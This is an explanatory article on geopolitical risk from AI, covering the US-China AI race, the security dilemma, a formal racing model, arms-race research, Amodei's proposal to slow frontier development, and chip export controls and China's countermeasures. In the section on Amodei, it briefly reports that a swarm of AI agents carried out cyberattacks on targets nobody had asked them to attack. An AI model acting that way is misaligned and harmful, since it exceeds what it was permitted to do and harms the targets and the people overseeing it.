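# Geopolitical risk from AI: the race between states, influence campaigns and dependence on foreign technology

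## What geopolitical risk from AI means

Geopolitical risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that the pursuit, use or control of AI worsens relations between states enough to cause or widen conflict. Pursuit refers to the AI race, in which governments and companies speed up their work because they fear a rival will get ahead. Use refers here to influence operations, coordinated efforts to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them. Control refers to most countries' dependence on chips, data centres and online platforms that a few foreign states and firms control and can threaten to cut off. Some critics call this dependence digital colonialism.

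None of these is itself a war, so we need to ask how each could lead to escalation. Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a dispute between states, from protest and sanctions up to war. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) recounts how the Korean War grew in scope, beginning as a civil conflict and rapidly drawing in Chinese and American forces. The Yom Kippur War of 1973 is an example of growing intensity, because it set off a nuclear alert during a supposed thaw between the United States and the Soviet Union.

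### Harm at second hand

Writers on AI safety have usually divided the dangers into accidents, where a system does something its makers did not intend, and misuse, where a person uses a working system to cause harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that this division covers only the last step in the causal chain. A technology can also do harm by changing the situation in which people make decisions, which they called structural risk.

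Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the European railway system before the First World War as an illustration. According to one prominent account of the war's origins, interlocking railway timetables forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, which helped turn largely defensive moves into a general war. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but if this account is even partly right, the trains contributed to a catastrophe while running as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving.

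Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example for AI concerns nuclear weapons. Deterrence depends on a state's ability to hit back after a nuclear strike. If AI made it much easier to track submarines and missile launchers by sifting sensor data, a government that feared losing its own launchers might feel pressure to act early in a crisis. The fighting that followed would not have to involve AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this scenario is, and the logic of their argument does not depend on its plausibility.

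Influence operations are a less clear case of structural risk, because someone misuses a system on purpose. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (Arda, 2024) describes a deepfake, a synthetic recording that passes for a real one, which spread on social media two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of September 2023. In the audio, the leader of a pro-NATO party seemed to discuss buying votes. Fact-checkers quickly identified it as fake, but a 48-hour ban on campaigning before the vote made it harder for them to spread the correction. The party came second to a pro-Russian rival, and nobody knows whether the recording affected the result. Any damage to the election came directly from the misuse. Geopolitical harm would begin later, when a government decides that a particular foreign state was responsible and chooses how to respond. That decision can do damage even if the government has blamed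 the wrong state.

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) call causes of this sort risk factors. A risk factor need not be a catastrophe itself, but it raises the chance of one or weakens people's ability to respond. They trace one path from rivalry over AI to war between great powers, and from there to nuclear and biological weapons. Another runs from unreliable information to publics that cannot agree on what to do in an emergency. Their argument assumes only the AI of 2022, not machines more intelligent than people.

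The same indirect reasoning can also point towards peace. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are alarmed on the whole, but in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) they concede that very capable AI might reduce scarcity, help inspectors monitor arms control agreements and correct some of the misperceptions that lead to war. Evidence that AI changes relations between states is therefore not enough to show that it makes them worse.

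### How risk taxonomies classify it

Researchers disagree about where geopolitical risk belongs in a list of AI risks, and whether it belongs at all. The largest collection, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), is a database whose 2026 version sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. None of the seven domains is geopolitical. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) draws 13 categories from a review of 86 papers and places arms races and geopolitical instability within a broad security category. Arda gives geopolitical pressures their own heading, as does the list of six catastrophic risks compared in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025).

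| Taxonomy | The AI race | Influence operations | Dependence on foreign technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slattery and colleagues | "Competitive dynamics", under socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under malicious actors and misuse | No entry of its own; the nearest is centralisation of power |
| Uuk and colleagues | Security | Nearest category: information | Nearest category: power |
| Arda | Geopolitical pressures | Malicious usage | Nearest entry: a "technopolar" world, in which technology firms act as geopolitical powers |
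| Chin | Geopolitical risk | Not among the six | Not among the six |

Sources disagree more about what the harm is than their labels suggest. The repository of Slattery and colleagues defines the danger of a race as competitors releasing unsafe and error-prone systems and does not include war in the definition, whereas Chin treats war as the entire danger.

Official documents on AI risk mostly leave out geopolitical risk. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes influence and manipulation, while systemic risks include effects on labour markets and human autonomy. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as Chin summarises it, lists four systemic risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss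 of control and harmful manipulation. A company could address all four without considering how a foreign government will react to its products. One reason for the omission is that a developer can test a model for hacking skill but not for its effect on relations between the United States and China. As a result, no one is clearly responsible for geopolitical risk.

### Chin's pathway from race to war

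Chin, a researcher in AI governance, divides each of the six risks into a hazard, an event that releases it, and a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with dangerous capabilities, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass death. Measures against this risk can start with the model.

In Chin's geopolitical pathway, countries come to see AI as a source of great power and race to develop it ahead of their rivals. The race raises tension until the international environment is unstable, and this instability is the hazard. An event then triggers the consequence, which is international conflict and war. Chin does not specify the event because almost any could be the trigger, and even a minor one may escalate quickly.

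One possible trigger is a collision between Chinese and Philippine vessels near Second Thomas Shoal in the South China Sea, where they already confront each other. The United States has a mutual defence treaty with the Philippines. The collision itself would have nothing to do with AI, but if it came after years of technology embargoes and talk of a race for global dominance, officials on both sides might be more likely to see it as a deliberate test and slower to accept an apology.

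Chin classes the risk as unintentional, since nobody in the pathway sets out to cause a war, and as non-linear, since small causes can have very large effects. The harm also affects people who had no part in the race. Geopolitical risk is the only one of the six that Chin labels second-order, meaning that it arises as an unintended result of an earlier effect. The remedies therefore lie mainly in managing relations between states, and much less in changing how engineers build or deploy AI.

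The pathway is helpful for showing how a war between AI powers could start. It would be a weak argument that war is likely, but Chin does not offer it as one, since it illustrates a single scenario and gives no probabilities. Because any event can serve as the trigger, almost any war between two AI powers would seem to confirm the pathway, and no period of peace could count against it. It also has no branch in which the crisis dies down, as most crises do.

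Kempkey and colleagues supply that branch. They study how smaller wars might pull in great powers, and they write the risk as a product:

risk of great power war = rate of smaller wars × share with great powers on opposing sides × share of those that build up pressure to escalate × (1 − share that is successfully de-escalated)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that twenty small wars break out in a decade, great powers back opposing sides in five of them, and dangerous pressure builds in two of those five. If diplomacy succeeds 95% of the time, the expected number of great power wars is 2 × 0.05, or 0.1 per decade. If it succeeds 90% of the time, the expected number doubles to 0.2, even though the world is no more violent and the powers are no more reckless. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether AI damages the means of calming a crisis, and less on whether it creates new quarrels.

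Kempkey and colleagues have a separate formula for background conditions, in which smaller wars multiply the existing risk of great power conflict and a multiplier of 1.0 means no effect. One could treat the AI race the same way, but neither they nor Chin estimate how far above 1.0 its multiplier would be.

### The Cold War comparison

Chin cites the Cold War as a precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union competed to spread their political and economic systems and never fought each other directly. But their rivalry made wars elsewhere, including in Vietnam and Afghanistan, bigger and more intense, even though the causes of those wars were often local. Chin suggests that a race for AI could do something similar.

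The same record can also be read more optimistically. Kempkey and colleagues count dozens of Cold War proxy wars, in which great powers backed opposing sides, and none became a direct war between the superpowers. They attribute this to good management, sometimes barely good enough, of a danger that stayed high throughout. Between 1977 and 1984, American early-warning systems gave 1,152 moderately serious false alarms, nearly three a week, and someone had to assess each one. In 41.4% of 58 cases where a great power had promised to defend an ally, the adversary escalated anyway. The absence of direct war also holds only for the superpowers, since Chinese and American soldiers fought each other in Korea.

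In their account, four things kept proxy conflicts from escalating: channels of communication built up over decades of crises, hours to decide, some distance between patrons and the forces they backed, and nuclear red lines that both sides recognised. They worry that autonomous weapons and AI-generated disinformation will weaken these safeguards. Yet AI could also improve early warning, and fighting through proxies can itself limit escalation, because a state that can deny involvement can also back down. They think it somewhat likely that this route raises the chance of great power war, and that the increase may be small.

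The comparison fits badly in other ways too. Arda points out that private firms drive AI development, whereas states controlled nuclear weapons, and that the world is no longer divided between two blocs. Verification is also harder. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that tests of what it can do are imprecise. Two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it would win. Finally, China's AI companies have relied heavily on American chip designs, whereas the Soviet Union did not rely on American suppliers for its missiles. China and the United States also both rely on factories in Taiwan.

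### Who controls the chips

The race between states is largely about building frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers train a model by passing enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs improve. Training a model and then running it for users both require compute, or computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Talent and data matter too, but chips are physical goods that cross borders, so governments can restrict them and researchers can at least try to count them.

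Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI compute at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia, and finds that the total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. Customs records show a similar concentration. *Geopolitics of AI*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

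Ownership of AI compute is even more lopsided. At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's total, while Chinese companies held just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips, and the Federal Reserve (2026) likewise treats its data on Chinese computing capacity as a lower bound because so little about it is public. Most of the compute behind America's lead belongs to a few firms, which answer to customers and shareholders as well as to a government.

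Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main domestic supplier of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. But Nvidia's lead depends on the Taiwanese company TSMC, which fabricates almost every leading AI chip. TSMC's factories are a chokepoint, meaning a part of the supply chain so concentrated that whoever controls it can cut others off. They are in Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a shock in semiconductor supply.

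## How competition over AI turns into a race between states

American companies hold most of the world's AI compute. Brookings' June 2026 podcast episode, *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, opens with President Trump saying the United States is ahead of China "by a lot". Other American officials sound less comfortable. That same month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead the country's "biggest risk" on AI. Two days later, Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, described America as the superhero of the contest and China as the supervillain, according to an article from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest* (2026). A theory older than modern AI helps explain why a government that is well ahead might still race.

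### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes to be safer make another feel less safe and respond in kind. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasts this with domestic life, where people can put bars on their windows without alarming their neighbors. States have fewer options of this kind. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy that could do so could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, Britain objected that the fleet could only be a weapon against Britain. Jervis thinks the British were partly right but overlooked how threatening their own navy looked to Germany.

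Two governments might both prefer mutual restraint to an arms race and still race because each fears being the only one to hold back. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It recommended building the line after comparing what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did and if both did, but it left out the case in which neither did.

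Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether other states can tell an offensive posture from a defensive one. Combining these two factors gives four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Postures look alike | Doubly dangerous: arms races are likely and crises tend to become wars | A dilemma remains, but states can often find compatible policies |
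| Postures look different | No dilemma, but aggression is possible and peaceful states must keep watch | Doubly stable |

Jervis thinks most of history has resembled the top right cell, and that Europe before 1914 came close to the top left.

AI makes it hard for states to tell offensive preparations from defensive ones, because its civilian and military uses look alike. Jervis notes that governments worry more about a rival's new railway when it has no commercial value, since only the army would then want it. Data centres always have commercial value, so rivals can't use that test on them. The same building can serve a hospital in the morning and a targeting system in the afternoon, and a satellite photograph would not show the difference. Defensive tools are also hard to identify, because a model that finds software flaws for engineers to repair can find the same flaws for an attacker.

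Progress in AI is also hard to observe. A state preparing to attack usually has to build offensive weapons first, and Jervis argues that this takes long enough to give its neighbours some warning. Software gives much less warning, because a laboratory can train a model in private and keep it for internal use. Rendall and colleagues observed that even inspectors with good access would have only imprecise tests. Governments therefore have to guess how far their rivals have got, and a cautious government will tend to guess high.

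Whether AI favours attack or defence is much less clear. If it makes defence easier, the security dilemma would be milder. But what leaders believe matters as much as the facts. In 1914 they thought that attacking brought a big advantage, but the war settled into years of stalemate in the trenches.

The theory explains only how states that are content with the existing order can frighten each other into a race. If China or the United States wants to change that order, as China would by taking Taiwan, the other has reason to be afraid, and reassurance will not remove that fear.

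### The racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

The security dilemma explains why states might build more AI, but not why they would build it less carefully. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the standard reference on why they would take less care. It presents a short mathematical model of development teams, which could be companies or countries.

Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, where e is that team's enmity towards the winner. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team with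 e = 0 therefore values a rival's success as much as its own, while a team with e = 1 values it no more than a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and one has a lead. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety below s − lead. Winning in this way would be worth slightly less than s − lead, while conceding is worth s × (1 − e). Overtaking is therefore worthwhile whenever s × e is larger than the lead. To stay in front, the leader can afford at most

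safety = lead / enmity, capped at 1

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can keep its safety level as high as 0.4 without being overtaken, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The second team would have to drop to 0.2 to win, and conceding is also worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader chose 0.6, the second team could overtake at just under 0.4 and do better than the 0.3 it would get by conceding. If enmity rises to 1 while the lead and the technology stay the same, the leader can go no higher than 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

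Because safety in the model is the ratio of lead to enmity, halving the enmity helps as much as doubling the lead. In debates about China, some people want a longer lead and others want a less hostile relationship; in the model, either would improve safety.

The lead in a real race is not fixed in advance, so Armstrong and colleagues average over all the leads that chance could produce, for each of three states of knowledge. With two teams and µ = 1, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

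| What the teams know | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own capability | 56% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Disaster is least likely when teams don't know where they stand in the race, a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team without that knowledge gains less from cutting precautions than one that can see a rival just behind it. More competitors usually increase the risk. With enmity at 0.5 and full knowledge, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 67%.

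The result about information is compatible with Jervis's view that being able to see what a rival is doing is one of the main ways out of the dilemma, because the two concern different kinds of knowledge. Jervis wants states to be able to see whether a rival's posture is aggressive, whereas the teams in the model learn only how close the race is. An inspection regime might therefore do harm if it revealed exactly how far China was behind the United States but nothing about China's precautions or intentions.

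How far we should trust the model depends on its assumptions, several of which push its results towards disaster. The first team to finish wins everything, so coming second by a week is as bad as coming second by ten years. Teams choose only once, and cannot punish a rival later for cutting corners or sign an agreement with it. Precautions only slow a team down. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objects to this last assumption because developers need some kinds of safety for their systems to work in the real world. The objection seems right for reliability, which customers pay for, but it is less convincing for rare catastrophic failures, which a customer may not see until it is too late.

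The percentages are therefore not forecasts. Nobody knows how to measure enmity on a scale from 0 to 1, or what a lead of 0.2 would be in months or chips. The disaster in the model is also an AI accident, not a war, so the model does not show whether racing makes states fight. Historians and political scientists have at least some data on that question.

### Whether arms races lead to war

*Arms Races and Escalation* (Wallace, 1979) looked at 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965 and measured whether the two sides' military spending had been rising quickly together before each dispute. Of the 28 disputes that followed such an arms race, 23 (82%) ended in war, compared with 3 of the other 71 (4%), a very large gap for this kind of research.

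Much of it came from how Wallace counted. He treated each pair of states as a separate case, so the two world wars, with many great powers on each side, supplied a large share of his wars. Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look*, merged these pairs into single disputes and used a different measure of military build-up. This left 86 disputes. Both sides had built up their militaries before 12 of them, and 3 of those 12 (25%) ended in war. Of the 74 disputes without a mutual build-up, 10 (about 14%) ended in war, so 10 of the 13 wars in Diehl's data began without an arms race. Because only 12 disputes followed a mutual build-up, one different outcome among them would change the 25% rate by about eight percentage points.

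Later findings fell between Wallace's and Diehl's. Sample, beginning with *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), found that mutual build-ups made disputes more likely to escalate, though mainly before 1945. Nuclear weapons may explain why the effect was weaker afterwards. Wallace and Diehl had both started from disputes, so they missed arms races that never led to one. *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) first identified arms races between rival states, then followed what happened, and found that racing raised the chance of both disputes and war.

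Arms races and war are probably linked, but much more weakly than Wallace's figures suggest. It is harder to tell whether arms races cause war, because governments that expect a war buy weapons for it. The two countries that matter most for AI also have nuclear weapons, which puts them in the group where Sample found the least effect. All of these studies measured military budgets, so they are hard to apply to AI, where most of the money is outside those budgets.

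### The competition in late 2026

The strongest models available to the public in late 2026 are American. The best Chinese models are some months behind, but China leads in open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published so others can run them on their own machines. Since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, American commentators have responded to each major Chinese release, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026, by asking who is winning.

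The American lead is larger in spending. American technology companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres, many of them in pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. In the Brookings article *China is running multiple AI races*, the China scholar Kyle Chan writes that Chinese developers mostly pursue other goals. They try to get more out of less computing power, to get people and businesses to adopt AI quickly, and to build it into physical products. They do so partly because their access to chips is limited and partly because of government policy. In testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives in April, Chan (2026) said that reaching AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers.

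If Chan is right, both countries could be ahead, the United States with the most capable model and China with AI in more of its factories. American officials would also be partly racing against a plan that Beijing does not have. But a government's goals can change faster than its industrial base. A country that has spent years on chips, engineers and cheap electricity could turn to AGI fairly quickly if its leaders came to think it mattered.

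Military adoption is the hardest part to compare because both governments keep so much of it secret. The US Defense Department's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In July 2025 the department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the Chinese state-owned arms maker Norinco had unveiled a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's AI. This evidence shows that both armed forces want the technology, but not which of them is ahead or how well any of it would work in a war.

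American officials do not agree on how to tell whether the United States has won the AI race. At a conference in September 2025, a White House adviser on AI, Sriram Krishnan, said that the country needed a "metric for winning", as Axios reported in *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). Speakers at the same event agreed that the United States must win, but disagreed over whether selling advanced chips to China would help or hurt. The security dilemma partly explains why they are so sure of the need to win when nobody has defined winning, since a government that cannot tell how much AI capability is enough will usually want more.

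### Whether "arms race" is the right name

An arms race, in the sense that Wallace and Diehl studied, is a competition in military strength. The simplest objection to using the term for AI is that most of the investment is commercial. Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, far more than the Pentagon's $1.8 billion request, even if secret programmes were several times larger than that. Microsoft and Google build data centres chiefly because they expect customers to pay for the results, and they would be competing with each other even if China did not exist.

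The objection is sound, but it does not address how the spending looks from abroad. Civilian and military uses of AI are so hard to tell apart that a rival's military planners may not be much reassured when the chips are bought by a civilian company, such as a bank.

*The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares how the US government, Chinese state media, users of the American forum Reddit and users of the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu wrote about DeepSeek in the months after it released R1. DeepSeek had trained R1 on Nvidia H800 chips, which Nvidia had made less powerful so that it could sell them in China under American export controls.

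The four groups drew different lessons from the same chip. American officials believed that restricting it could hold China back but that the controls had gaps, and they took DeepSeek's success as a reason to tighten them. Xinhuanet, the website of China's state news agency, presented that success as proof that an American blockade had failed. Redditors were more interested in Nvidia's share price, which fell so sharply on 27 January 2025 that the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value. On Zhihu, engineers who cheered DeepSeek also pointed out that it still depended on Nvidia's CUDA software.

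Liu and Widder conclude that officials partly create the race they describe. Officials use claims about a race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite the resulting data centres and workarounds as proof of the race. The Chinese model R1 gave both governments a reason to break this cycle, since it performed competitively with a small fraction of the compute that people assumed its American rivals needed. American officials instead treated efficient Chinese models as a reason to build faster.

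Some companies also profit from the loop. Transformer reports that Palantir and Scale AI, two American companies that sell AI to the military, pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget to counter China. Scale AI's Alexandr Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Both companies later won lucrative government contracts. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* complains that talk of competition has made cooperation unthinkable for many in Washington and Silicon Valley, even though Chinese leaders are open to sharing what they have learned.

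Liu and Widder's evidence shows that people interpret the competition in ways that suit them, not that there is no competition. Their study covers the reaction to one model, and the users of Reddit and Zhihu are not representative of either country's public. More importantly, a race that is mainly in people's heads can still be dangerous. The statesmen Jervis describes acted on their beliefs about attack and defence before 1914, with real consequences. If officials in both capitals believe they are in a race, spend accordingly and read each other's spending as a threat, they are in a race regardless of how it started.

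"AI race" is therefore the safer term. It covers firms as well as states and does not imply that the competitors are mainly stockpiling weapons. It still suggests a single track with one finish line, and Chan's work casts more doubt on that part of the metaphor than on any other.

### Amodei's case for keeping a lead

The most discussed argument about the race in 2026 came from a competitor in it, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought that slowing down might add a year or two before models reached critical levels of capability,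 and that this time could greatly reduce the risk.

Under his plan, companies would first give outside evaluators access similar to that of their own employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

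Amodei argues that companies in democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because those projects could overtake them if they slowed more. He expects such projects to take risks that American companies are avoiding, and thinks that even if nothing went wrong, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore also asked the US government to stop sales of powerful chips and chip-making equipment to China, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

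Much as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader can use its lead to make time for safety, and a larger lead gives it more time. The plan runs into difficulty if the American lead is only a matter of months, because American companies could not then slow down by a year or two on their own without losing it. They would need either a longer lead or an agreement with China.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States should not stop developing AI while China continues, and that democracies need strong defences. He disputes the argument that a Chinese lead in AI would lead to Chinese domination of the world. He asks what the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last. A country might be ahead in mathematics, factory robots or cyberattack, and an American company might have the best model in September and lose first place in October.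 Drones also need minerals, factories, engineers and supply chains, which a better model does not supply by itself. A lead would be dangerous if it let one side do something specific that the other could not counter, such as disable the other's weapons, and Bauschard wants Amodei to say which capability he means.

Bauschard's objection is a good one, because the quoted passage on China names only one example, the drones, and does not explain how a better model would lead to a decisive advantage. Perhaps AI that speeds up its own development would turn a small lead into a large one, but that claim needs an argument.

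His other main criticism is weaker. He accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control and then treating Chinese AI as an obedient tool of the Chinese state. But the quoted passage covers both possibilities. Chinese projects might lose control of their systems, and if they did not, the state could use them. Amodei can consistently fear both outcomes when he does not know which will happen.

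Other critics questioned Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial racing is dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked why the industry should police itself. In *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), the Chinese newspaper Global Times quoted an expert who called Amodei's language "hostile" and "groundless". Anthropic would indeed gain if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips, which is a reason to check the argument carefully but doesn't show that it is wrong. Leavy (2026) criticised the plan from the opposite side in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

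The objection that best fits the racing model appeared in a reader's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026). The writer, a freelance policy adviser, thought it unrealistic to call China authoritarian and a grave danger and then expect it to negotiate. The writer cites a study in which describing adversaries negatively made the public less willing to cooperate with them against a common threat, but admits that the study did not test political leaders. In the model's terms, Amodei wants to increase the lead, and the writer warns that the way Amodei asks for it also increases the enmity. Beijing called the plan a Cold War script, which gives the warning some support.

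Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) still argues that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first, and that the United States should pursue coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Whether the United States can do both depends largely on how China reacts to the controls. They give the leading country more time for safety if they extend its lead more than they increase hostility, but otherwise they leave it with less room for caution than before.

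## How chip export controls and countermeasures raise tension

Export controls are government rules that ban the sale of certain goods or services to foreign buyers or require a license for it. The United States has revised its controls on AI chips repeatedly since October 2022, and China has answered several rounds with controls of its own. Two political scientists developed a theory by studying banks and the internet that explains fairly well why chips became a means of pressure between states.

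### Weaponised interdependence

Farrell and Newman (2019) argued in *Weaponized interdependence* that globalisation often concentrates power, contrary to a common liberal view that it would spread power across many countries. They reasoned that networks grow unevenly. A new bank, for example, joins the payment system that most other banks already use, so a few hubs end up with most of the connections. Many of these hubs are in the United States.

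A state that controls a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after a prison design in which one guard could see every cell. It can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments, has served both purposes. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks.

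Farrell and Newman argue that to do this, a state needs both a hub on its territory and domestic institutions that can use it, such as an agency with the legal power to give companies orders. For chips, the United States has the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls.

In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Drezner (2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its place in a network to gain "a bargaining advantage over others". The American chip controls fit this definition only partly. In a bargain, the target can get relief by making concessions, but the main purpose of the controls has been to keep computing power from China, whatever Beijing offers. A government that believes no concession would end the pressure has more reason to retaliate or find another supplier.

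### Chokepoints in the AI chip supply chain

Engineers at a company such as Nvidia design an AI chip with specialised software. A factory then prints the design onto silicon in dozens of layers, using machines that cost up to several hundred million dollars each. Other plants make high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it running without delays. The factory or a contractor packages the processor and memory together, and other firms build the packages into servers for data centres.

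| Stage | Main suppliers | Who could cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Design and design software | Nvidia and other American firms | United States |
| Chipmaking machines | ASML (Netherlands), Tokyo Electron (Japan), several American firms | Netherlands, Japan and the United States |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | Taiwan; the United States by law; China by force |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | South Korea and the United States |
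| Rare earths and magnets, used in motors and precision machinery | Chinese mines and refineries | China |
| Data centres for rent | Mostly American firms, with many sites in Southeast Asia | United States and the host countries |

Taiwan's factories are the most dangerous of these chokepoints. The United States has no territorial authority over TSMC, but under its foreign direct product rule it claims authority over products that foreign companies make with American technology. A chip made in Taiwan with American software and machines can therefore need an American licence before it goes to China. Beijing has no comparable legal power over TSMC, but it could stop the factories with a blockade or an invasion, which would cut off the supply of chips to everyone, including China.

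### The first rounds, 2022 to early 2025

The controls of October 2022 restricted sales to China of the fastest AI chips and of the machines for making advanced chips. The rule covered chips that exceeded two thresholds, one for processing power and one for the speed at which they exchanged data with other chips. Because the US Bureau of Industry and Security published the exact thresholds, Nvidia could design new chips to comply with them. It first made the H800, which kept the processing power but had slower links, and DeepSeek later trained on it. In 2023 the Bureau dropped the test for link speed, which brought the H800 under the controls. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had much less processing power but enough memory to be useful for running already-trained models.

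Chinese companies could also buy chips through subsidiaries abroad. According to *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, a rule of November 2023 therefore required a licence for chip sales to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going. Chips also reached Chinese companies through smuggling and through TSMC, which found in 2024 that chips it had made for another customer had ended up in Huawei's AI processors.

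China responded in 2023 by requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In December 2024 BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* extended the American controls to high-bandwidth memory and more foreign-made machinery. A day after the announcement, China banned exports of both metals to the United States.

The Biden administration's last major step was BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and controlled the parameters of some advanced models. American companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

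### Rare earths and the truce of 2025

Rare earths are metals needed to make powerful permanent magnets for electric motors, missiles and fighter jets. China refines most of the world's supply. In April 2025, after President Trump sharply raised tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths, and some carmakers abroad soon had to halt production. The immediate cause was tariffs rather than chip controls, but Beijing learned from the episode how much pressure it could apply.

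On 29 September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended American restrictions on blacklisted companies to subsidiaries at least half owned by them. Buying through a subsidiary had been another easy way to avoid the controls. Ten days later, China announced much wider controls on rare earths and magnets. In effect copying the foreign direct product rule, they would have covered foreign products containing even tiny amounts of Chinese material. Exports for advanced chipmaking would have faced closer scrutiny. Trump then threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods.

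Both governments then backed down. According to the law firm Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025), China suspended its October restrictions after Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea, and BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule until 9 November 2026.

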